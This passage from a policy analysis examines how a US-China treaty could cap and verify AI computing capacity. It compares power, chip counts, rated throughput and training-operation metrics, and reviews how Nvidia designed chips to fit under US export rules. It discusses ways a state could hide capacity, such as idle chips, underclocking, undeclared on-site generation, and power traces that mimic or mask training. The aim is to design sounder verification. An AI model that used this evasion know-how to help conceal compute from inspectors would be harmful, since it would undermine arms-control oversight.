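Chinese negotiators might suspect that a power cap was designed to take away their main advantage. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of advanced silicon but not of electricity, and that since about 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Huawei can therefore use more chips and more power for the same work. In the United States, by contrast, data centre developers already struggle to get enough electricity. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* calls power the "inescapable constraint" on AI infrastructure, though NVIDIA has an obvious interest in promoting a measure on which its chips do well.

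Electricity is also cheap compared with the hardware. ChinaTalk estimates that three years of power for its 400 MW site would cost about $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States, roughly a tenth of the cost of the computing equipment in each case. Inefficient chips therefore add little to a Chinese operator's costs today. Under a power cap, their inefficiency would also reduce the number of chips the operator could run.

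The suspicion is well founded if the ceiling is low enough to restrict both countries, but a higher ceiling would restrict the United States first. The 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 would draw about 12 gigawatts at the system power of a Blackwell rack, about 2 kilowatts per chip. Huawei's 1.5 million would draw about 2.3 gigawatts at the supernode's 1.6 kilowatts per chip. Both totals are rough, because the two companies sell several models and many Nvidia chips go to third countries. Still, if each country started with no chips and a ceiling of 5 gigawatts, Nvidia's production would reach the American ceiling in about five months, while Huawei's would take more than two years to reach the Chinese one.

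The United States would then have a reason to prefer a low ceiling and China a high one, even if both accepted megawatts as the unit. China would also have to consider that, once its chip supply recovered, it would reach the ceiling with less efficient hardware and its surplus electricity would no longer help.

### How a meter reading can mislead

**Mixed use.** A meter at the site boundary doesn't distinguish AI chips from other equipment. ChinaTalk sets aside 48 MW of its 400 MW site for ordinary processors and storage, and a site with a large cloud business might need much more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. A mining company could replace its machines with accelerators over a few months without changing the site's power consumption. If the treaty exempted sites that did no AI work, inspectors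 would have to keep checking those sites for it.

**Idle capacity.** Metered load depends on how hard the equipment is working, so it is a poor measure of how much equipment there is. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of accelerators, measured idle power at 20 per cent of the rating for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and 80 per cent for Cerebras's wafer-sized processor. If the B200 resembles the older Nvidia chips, the chips in the whole Nvidia fleet would draw only about 20 MW when idle. A state could own several times the intended number of chips, leave most of them idle and switch them on after quitting the treaty.

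Power consumption also varies with the task. In the same tests, the two Nvidia chips drew 50 to 60 per cent of their rated power while generating text. Huawei's Ascend 910B, rated at 400 watts, averaged 148 watts while multiplying matrices that consist mostly of zeros, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026). A fleet with a steady load of 100 MW might therefore contain chips rated at 100 MW in total running at full power, or more than twice as many doing lighter work.

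Grid connection capacity has the opposite problem, since it counts buildings without chips. ChinaTalk notes that many Chinese data centres stand idle, partly because they lack advanced chips. China would have to use part of its allowance on these sites or give up their connections.

An owner with gas turbines or solar panels on site can run more equipment than the grid connection would support. A site with a 100 MW connection and 100 MW of its own generation could draw 200 MW, but the utility's records would show only 100 MW. The treaty would have to require meters between the computing halls and every power source, including batteries and backup generators.

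**Underclocking.** An operator can also get more work from each watt by running chips more slowly. The power a circuit uses for switching is roughly proportional to clock speed times the square of voltage, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, a 20 per cent slower clock cuts switching power by almost half. Suppose 20 per cent of a chip's rated power does not vary with clock speed. The slowed chip would then draw 61 per cent of its rated power, so the operator could run 64 per cent more chips within the same cap and do about 31 per cent more arithmetic.

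*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested power limits on real chips. On a task limited by memory, an H200 held to 400 watts did more work per unit of energy than an H100 at its full 700 watts. Much of that advantage comes from the H200's faster memory, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the power limit. Performance also became unstable at 300 watts and below, which suggests that operators can slow their chips only so far. Within that limit, underclocking favours the country with spare chips, currently the United States.

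Underclocking would also undermine a cap on rated power. A manufacturer could sell a 700-watt chip with a 400-watt limit set in software and raise the limit later. Inspectors would have to rate the chip at the highest power its hardware and cooling could sustain.

### Power as a check on declared chips

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor electricity consumption to find hidden data centres. None of the four proposals that set numerical thresholds expresses them in watts. This makes sense because power is useful for checking whether a declaration is plausible, but is a poor way to compare how much AI work two different fleets can do.

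Suppose China declares that a site contains only 100 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, whose IT equipment should draw about 60 MW at full load. If meters inside the building showed 90 MW, inspectors would have to account for the other 30 MW, which is enough for another 50 supernodes. A reading of 40 MW would be consistent with the declaration but not prove it, since the site could contain extra chips that were switched off.

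The check works best when inspectors have also identified the chips. The declared supernodes have a peak of 29 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, but Blackwell racks drawing the same 60 MW would have a peak of 74 exaFLOP/s. An owner who secretly replaced the supernodes with Blackwell racks would raise the site's throughput by a factor of 2.6 without changing the meter reading.

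## Check what satellites and inspectors can measure

A power meter is useful only at a site that inspectors know about and may enter. Without permission to enter, a government checking a rival's total has only satellite images, sales records and whatever its intelligence services can learn. These give a reasonable estimate of how much electricity a large data centre can use, a much rougher one of its computing capacity, and almost no information about what the chips are doing. To learn more, the government needs inspectors, then instruments, then access to the training runs, and each step exposes more of the rival's secrets.

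### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of data centres lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. AI chips give off so much heat that cooling units with large fans usually stand on the roof or around the building. Rows of generators supply backup power, and a substation connects the site to the grid. In China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables leaving it are still visible. Scher and colleagues add that large sites have distinctive thermal signatures.

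The cooling equipment also allows a measurement. Analysts count the units and fans, estimate from makers' specifications how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that value. It expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it had tuned the model to some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

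Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes worse errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Neither images nor meter readings show which chips a site contains, so converting power into computing capacity is much less reliable. The table compares four sites, using figures from Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, *Google Omaha* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit throughput.

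| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

An analyst who assumed that the Huawei site held the same chips as Abilene would estimate its capacity at 210,000 H100-equivalents, 2.6 times Epoch AI's estimate. For most sites, Epoch AI calculates capacity from power, so the last column partly reflects its assumptions about the chips. It usually infers the chip model from who owns the chips and when the site opened. That works well for a site where Huawei owns the chips, but other Chinese companies have both Ascend and Nvidia hardware.

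Images can also show roughly when a building starts operating. On 5 March 2026, one of the Horinger buildings had a crane over it and no water vapour above its cooling towers. By 12 May, images showed the coloured blurs that moving fan blades produce, and there were cars outside. Epoch AI then raised its estimate for the site from 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents. It had also assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were full, based on reports about the area rather than the images.

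### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW and may fail below that. The figure is based on a single open study from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier on satellite images. The classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

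However, cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit in this range. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres, and an array of towers looks odd beside such a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

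Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the number depends on the hardware. With complete systems, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,500 H100-equivalents in Nvidia's Blackwell racks and 4,900 in Huawei's 384-chip Ascend supernodes. The smallest Ascend site that satellites can detect therefore has less than half the computing capacity of the smallest detectable Blackwell site. This helps the United States more than China, unless the Chinese site uses Nvidia chips.

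Among the cluster limits in the published proposals, only the two outright bans, by Miotti and Aguirre, are set high enough for satellites to help much, at about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts at 16 H100-equivalents, which use about 24 kilowatts, roughly 1/400 of the satellite detection limit. Concealment makes detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

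Other remote methods mostly supplement satellites. Utility records could reveal a large, steady load, but many factories have one too. The rival's utilities would also have to share the records, though Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence, which would make sharing easier. Intercepting communications reveals little about training, because the heaviest traffic never leaves the building. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion.

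Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much a small research group can find using commercial images and public documents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by September 2026 the catalogue covered 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity, at 86 sites. The catalogue now has 99 sites, and the latest estimate of its coverage is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The increase from 15 per cent partly reflects a change of measure, because the first figure is a share of chips and the later ones are shares of capacity.

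The remaining 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. Its wide confidence interval is a bigger problem for a treaty, because it means nobody outside governments and companies knows the world total well enough to tell how much is missing.

### Sales and ownership records

Records can account for chips in buildings too small for satellites to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, more than both reference fleets combined.

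Epoch AI estimated chip ownership from revenue figures, without tracing individual chips. Its *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, then divides that half using analysts' estimates. It attributes 21 per cent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, and 8 per cent each to Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that the results show who owns the chips, not who uses them. The results also don't show where the chips are.

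Errors in these estimates can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, its first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 2.5 million, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed a few weeks later. For Huawei's 2025 production, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips and SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, though the lower figure may include only chips made entirely in China. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The upper figure is four times its median estimate of the Nvidia capacity that Chinese customers have officially bought since 2022.

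Public records also reveal more about American companies than Chinese ones. For Nvidia, Epoch AI can use quarterly revenue and customers' filings. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW at the end of 2024, from which Epoch AI calculated 1,472 watts of IT power per H100. A separate calculation from server specifications gave a similar figure of 1,454 watts. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei mainly summarise other analysts' work. A treaty that relied on public records would therefore leave China better informed than the United States.

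Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because there are so few suppliers: TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. That list describes Nvidia's supply chain much better than Huawei's. To track new Ascend chips, inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories and to memory makers such as CXMT, where they could also learn the companies' secret yields.

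### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can easily count declared chips once they are allowed to enter a site. Scher and Thiergart write that governments could immediately send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. This method works equally well for Nvidia and Ascend hardware. It doesn't require the makers' help, though lists of serial numbers would make it easier to spot a missing or duplicate chip. But it reveals the number and model of the chips, the site's layout and how the operator has connected the machines. Governments may consider some of this sensitive, especially at military sites.

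Inspectors need not open every server. If a share *f* of the servers contains something other than the declared chips, the probability of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The Ascend fleet would fill 37,500 eight-chip servers. If 1 per cent of them were wrongly declared, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these. The Nvidia fleet would need a sample of about the same size, though it would fill only 12,500 servers. The inspectors have to choose the servers themselves, without warning. Sampling can't find chips at undeclared sites.

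Once inspectors know how many chips of each model are present, they can calculate total die area, memory and rated throughput from the per-chip values, which a laboratory can check on a few samples. To check interconnect limits, they would also have to examine cables, ports and switches.

### Instruments that stay behind

Instruments can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. Power meters are the simplest, and they work on both countries' hardware without the makers' help. Their readings show when a site is busy, which might interest a military or commercial rival. Several research groups have also tried to identify the computing work from the pattern of power use.

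In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a fast current probe to a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's updates to the model's parameters.

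At an error rate of 3 per cent, inspectors would still mislabel 3,000 chips each time they took a reading from the whole Nvidia fleet. Repeated readings would cancel out random mistakes, but not those the operator causes on purpose. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested this weakness on modelled power traces. It included five loads that rose and fell like training but involved none, and all three of the rules tested classed them as training in at least 97 per cent of traces. Two of the rules recognised asynchronous training, in which chips don't all update together, only 59 and 47 per cent of the time.

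The evidence also comes almost entirely from American hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used an Nvidia H200. Ascend chips may have different power patterns, so inspectors would need labelled recordings from them before they could use the same technique. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to an operator's code could supply such labels, but they expect classifying workloads by power draw to be difficult against a state that wants to defeat it.

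Network monitors provide more direct evidence of the work being done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic. The gateway can run on ordinary network connections, so it should suit both countries' sites. The design is schematic, and it checks whether the operator has declared everything, not whether the declared work is legal.

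Monitoring traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but the two countries' chips use different interconnects. Nvidia's NVLink and Huawei's Unified Bus would need separate taps, and designers would probably need technical details from both companies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that engineers could add some kinds of tap to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

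A treaty could also restrict traffic instead of having inspectors interpret it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the corrections that training sites exchange. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and the method would need only minor changes to existing technology. DiLoCo and similar training methods would weaken this restriction.

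### Checking the training runs

None of these instruments counts training operations directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that power and bandwidth monitors can confirm their own readings but not the computation inside the chips. Satellite images give only an upper limit on operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger implies that the site could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^27 16-bit operations a year, which would not rule out a training run of 10^27 operations.

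To count operations, inspectors need what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a banned run. A lower limit requires a more exact register. At 40 per cent of peak, either reference fleet performs about 2.8 × 10^27 operations a year. An unexplained 1 per cent would be far too little for a run of 10^27 operations but enough for 28 runs of 10^24, each of which would take the whole fleet about three hours.

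Inspectors can check entries by rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trust. Suppose an operator divides a run of 10^27 operations into 100,000 segments and saves the model after each. By the same formula as for servers, inspectors who rerun 300 random segments have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one if 1 per cent are false. At 40 per cent utilisation, repeating those 3 × 10^24 operations would take 1,000 B200s about 39 days or 1,000 Ascend 910Cs about 115 days. Chips of different makes round numbers slightly differently, so the trusted data centre would need both kinds, and probably software help from both makers.

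Reruns expose the most valuable secrets: the code, the training data and the model's parameters. The trusted data centre has to protect them from the other side's inspectors. It also has to detect code and data made to deceive a rerun, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this among the unsolved research problems.

Built-in features that securely log a chip's activity could reduce the need for reruns. Nvidia's chips already have Confidential Computing, which can run mutually approved code without revealing either side's data, although the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this kind of protection would hold up against every state. The United States and China would also have to trust logs from chips made by each other's companies, Nvidia and Huawei, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems.

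Scher and Thiergart describe a way around this. A separate secure processor beside each chip would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version within two years. The UN board reports much wider disagreement about this kind of hardware, with some estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and others saying it is impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, because inspectors who remained unsure could have the power switched off. But they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other, and neither government is likely to readily let its rival shut down its sites.

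People are the other source of information about workloads. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, none of which depends on the make of chip. Governments could start these soonest, but their success would depend on how many employees knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

### Metrics and methods compared

The table sets each metric against the methods, with the size of the error where someone has estimated it.

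| Metric | Satellite images | Sales and ownership records | Inspectors on site | Instruments or workload access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of estimates | Permits and utility records; error unknown | Meter reading | Continuous record |
| Number of chips | Only by assuming a chip model | 1.8 times too high for Trainium2; fourfold spread for 2025 Ascends | Exact at declared sites | Cameras show removals |
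| Rated throughput (TPP) | 2.6 times too high if analysts mistake Ascends for Blackwells | Error in the count, plus the mix of models | Count × type rating | Not needed |
| Die area and memory | Only by assuming a chip model | Error in the count, plus the mix of models | Count × figures from samples | Not needed |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Not visible | Error unknown | Cables, ports and switches | Traffic monitors |
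| Delivered throughput | Not visible | Not recorded | Only in a demonstration | Needs details of the workload |
| Training operations | Upper limit only | Not recorded | Not visible | Accounting and reruns; error unknown |

Buildings and power are the easiest metrics for a rival to see, but they are the least closely tied to what an AI developer can achieve. Training operations are the most closely tied, but measuring them requires access that neither government has ever given the other. Rated throughput lies between the two. Inspectors can calculate it without seeing any code, but they have to enter the building.

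Moving from counting chips to counting operations therefore increases intrusion more than switching between hardware metrics does. This makes ease of verification a weaker reason to use die area or power as the unit of a cap. Once inspectors can count and identify the chips, determining rated throughput takes hardly any extra work, and this metric treats the two reference fleets almost equally.

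## Test the metric against chips designed to fit under it

Inspectors may measure a metric accurately and still miss capacity if engineers can design chips that score low on it but perform well. US export controls provide the best record of how engineers do this. The US government set limits on AI chips for China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. Each time, Nvidia had new chips ready for Chinese customers in about a month.

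### The 2022 rule and the interconnect cut

The first rule, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to chips that met two conditions at once:

- links that exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out memory
- a rating of 4,800 or more, calculated as trillions of operations per second times bit length, which is TPP under an earlier name

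Nvidia's A100 barely met both conditions, with 600 GB/s and a TPP of 4,992. Because a chip was restricted only if it met both, Nvidia needed to change only one. It cut the link speed to 400 GB/s, kept the arithmetic performance the same and sold the result as the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* calls essentially the same chip. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* puts its link speed at around 300 GB/s, but Lenovo Press' specification sheet gives 400 GB/s.

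| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 (plug-in card) | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 757 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 12,104 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Interconnect (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 900 |

The H800's lower arithmetic and memory figures come from its plug-in card format, since the plug-in version of Nvidia's H100 has the same figures. The export version mainly lost link speed and the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need but AI training doesn't.

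Both chips were good for training. Splitting each layer of a large model over eight chips running at the H100's speed takes about 37 GB/s in each direction, and the H800 still had 200 GB/s. Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of them. In 2023, American officials also wrote that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable" training capability.

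Chinese designers used the same loophole, slowing their own chips to stay below 600 GB/s, according to Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022). The American limit applied to them because it also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology.

### The 2023 rule and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the interconnect condition and added a second measure:

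performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which all advanced processes use. It excludes memory dies. It also excludes logic dies from older processes with flat transistors, so a maker can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap older dies to the package.

The rule had two levels of control for data-centre chips. The stricter level required a licence. The milder level let exporters notify the government and ship if it did not object within 25 days.

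| TPP | Licence | Notification | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any density | – | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | density of 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | below 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | density of 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | – | – | any density |

The bureau's stated purpose was to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together match a restricted one. The thresholds do this by making weaker chips expensive. To escape both requirements, a chip rated just below 4,800 needs 3,000 square millimetres of advanced silicon, about three and a half times the area of the largest die a factory can print. A chip rated just below 2,400 needs 750 square millimetres.

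Commentators disagree about how far a chip exceeds the limit because they use different thresholds. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and a TPP of 15,824, which is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. IFP, an American think tank, says the H200 exceeds the threshold almost tenfold, because a chip that dense needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600.

Removing the interconnect condition was enough to catch the A800 and H800, because both chips have a TPP above 4,800. Density had little to do with it, although Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that it would. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the new limits already covered the A800, the H800 and several other products, more than three weeks before their official start date, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

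Performance density would be an unfair treaty unit for the United States. The B200 scores 22.5 and the Ascend 910C about 9.0, so a ceiling of 10 would ban the whole Nvidia fleet and allow the whole Ascend fleet. Performance density also doesn't measure how many chips a country has. It is better used to decide which chips a treaty covers.

### The H20 and the missing memory limit

Nvidia responded with the H20. It kept the H100's large die but switched off or slowed most of the arithmetic units. This brought the TPP to 2,368 (1.3 per cent below the 2,400 line) and the density to 2.9 (9 per cent below the 3.2 line). The large die, a disadvantage under an area cap, kept the density low enough.

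The rule had no limit on memory bandwidth, and Nvidia raised it from the H100's 3.3 TB/s to 4.0 TB/s in the H20. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reports that one of the new chips is more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. This almost exactly matches the H20's advantage in bandwidth, as expected for decode. The H20's machine balance at 16 bits is only 37 operations per byte, compared with 281 for the B200, so it is poor value for large-batch training but very good for generating text. Chinese customers evidently agreed, since sales grew by 50 per cent a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*.

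Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched more systematically for designs that comply with the rules and found the same weakness. The best compliant designs were 4 per cent better at prefill and 27 per cent better at decode than a restricted chip.

Regulators responded in stages. In December 2024 they restricted high-bandwidth memory, but only as a separate product. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that this control does not cover memory in the same package as a processor, and the H20 remained among the best chips Nvidia could export. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip with matching memory or interconnect bandwidth. Sales stopped for months, until the Commerce Department reportedly began issuing licences in August, according to Campfyre's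 *As Chinese firms scale and U.S. export rules tighten*, a repost of a trade-press article. In December President Trump approved exports of the much stronger H200, after refusing to allow the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. A January 2026 rule then set a numerical threshold for memory bandwidth.

A treaty that capped only total TPP would have the same gap. A cap of 3.6 billion TPP, the total for the Nvidia fleet of 100,000 B200s, would allow 1.52 million chips like the H20. Their combined memory bandwidth would be about 6,100 petabytes a second, 7.6 times that of the B200s. The swap would take almost eight times as much silicon, so it would appeal only to a state with more chips than its allowance lets it use, which for now is the United States. The new chips would need 146 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is about a month of Nvidia's estimated 2026 supply but more than six years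 of Huawei's domestic supply.

### Splitting one chip into four

Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal chips, each with a quarter of the arithmetic, memory, links and silicon.

| Measure | One H100 | Four quarter-chips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of each chip | 15,824 | 3,956 | falls below 4,800 |
| Interconnect of each chip (GB/s) | 900 | 225 | falls below 600 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | none |
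| Total TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | none |
| Total die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | none |
| Total memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | none |
| Number of chips | 1 | 4 | rises |
| Wafers needed | – | – | falls, because more small dies work |

A limit on each chip's TPP or links would miss all four. Performance density would catch them, but only because each still has a TPP above 1,600. If the H100 were split into ten chips, each would have a TPP of 1,582, and the 2023 rule would not cover them at any density. The buyer would have to package, power and connect ten chips instead of one, and might lose much of the speed by doing so.

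Nvidia's B30A was nearly a real case of splitting. It has one processor die where the full Blackwell chip has two, so a buyer who wanted the full chip's throughput could have ordered twice as many. Huawei could similarly sell the two dies of an Ascend 950 in separate packages, without designing a new die. Each would have a TPP of 3,400, below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would stay at about 8.5, so the American test would still apply.

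A state can't evade a cap on its national total by splitting capacity across smaller chips, as long as every chip counts. But negotiators will want to exempt small chips to avoid inspecting laptops and cars, and a per-chip exemption would make splitting effective again. If a treaty ignored chips with a TPP below 1,600, a state could match either reference fleet with about 2.3 or 2.4 million small chips, none of which would count. Huawei would find this easier than Nvidia, because it already builds its largest machines by joining thousands of weaker chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues prevents this by applying its exemption to the total capacity of a cluster.

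### Sparse ratings

Many chips can skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called structured sparsity. On Nvidia's chips, the developer prunes the model so that at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip stores the other two and their positions, and finishes the multiplication in about half the time. Makers count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the advertised speed.

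Pruning can make a model worse, and developers normally train large models with dense matrices, so the doubled figure overstates the speed most of them get. The US rules have to exclude it expressly from TPP because they otherwise use the highest speed in the maker's manual or brochure. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists both of the A800's 16-bit speeds, 312 teraFLOP/s and the doubled 624, which is marked with an asterisk. The H800's sheet gives only the asterisked number, 1,513. Anyone who missed the asterisk would calculate a TPP of 24,208 instead of 12,104.

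Even specialists confuse sparse and dense speeds. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) says the H200 has 13 times the computing performance of the H20, but it compares the H200's sparse 8-bit speed with the H20's dense one. With dense speeds for both, the ratio is 6.7, which matches McGuire's figure.

Counting only dense operations leaves a smaller loophole. A designer could give a chip modest dense speed but add circuits that skip the zeros when seven of every eight values are zero, and developers might learn to use them. A treaty could rate each chip at its dense speed or half its sparse speed, whichever is higher. This would not change the ratings of today's Nvidia chips, and it would still count most of the capacity of a chip built to exploit the loophole.

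### Circuits that are switched off

The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" fast links, so a limit that software could lift did not exempt a chip. Nvidia told AI Business that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the threshold. A chipmaker can make such a limit permanent by blowing tiny fuses on the die, or set it in firmware, which is easier to reverse. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Intel disabled a set of vector instructions in its 2021 Alder Lake processors first in microcode, the processor's internal software, and later by fusing it off.

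Outsiders can't easily tell which method a maker has used. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article says the H20 has 78 working cores, compared with up to 132 on an H100. If so, Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining cores to about a quarter of their normal speed, because 78 full-speed cores would deliver 59 per cent of the H100's arithmetic and the H20 delivers 15 per cent. The comment is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how Nvidia slowed the cores.

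A million H20s have a peak of 148 exaFLOP/s as sold, but they would reach 989 exaFLOP/s if the same dies could run at full speed. The safe rule for a treaty is to rate a chip by all the circuits on its die unless the maker can show inspectors that the reduction in performance is permanent.

That rule would penalize Huawei for a legitimate practice, switching off cores to salvage defective dies. If defects explain why the Ascend 950DT on sale is slower than the one Huawei announced, counting the full design would overstate each chip's performance by about a quarter. Inspectors would need a way to distinguish defective cores from working cores that were switched off, perhaps by trying to reactivate the disabled cores on randomly sampled chips.

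### Chips at the edge of a definition

A limit also catches products it was not aimed at. Before the 2023 rule, CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* warned that a limit on computing power alone could catch graphics chips for video games. The rule did restrict a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which appears on Nvidia's list of restricted products in The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China*. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D.

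The rule spared weaker gaming chips by exempting those with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker had not "designed or marketed" for data centres. The exemption therefore depends partly on marketing, and a government could tell its manufacturers how to market their chips. About 750,000 cards rated just below 4,800 would match either reference fleet in total TPP. Ning and Wentzlaff propose basing the exemption instead on design features that make a gaming chip inherently poor at AI, which would be harder to fake.

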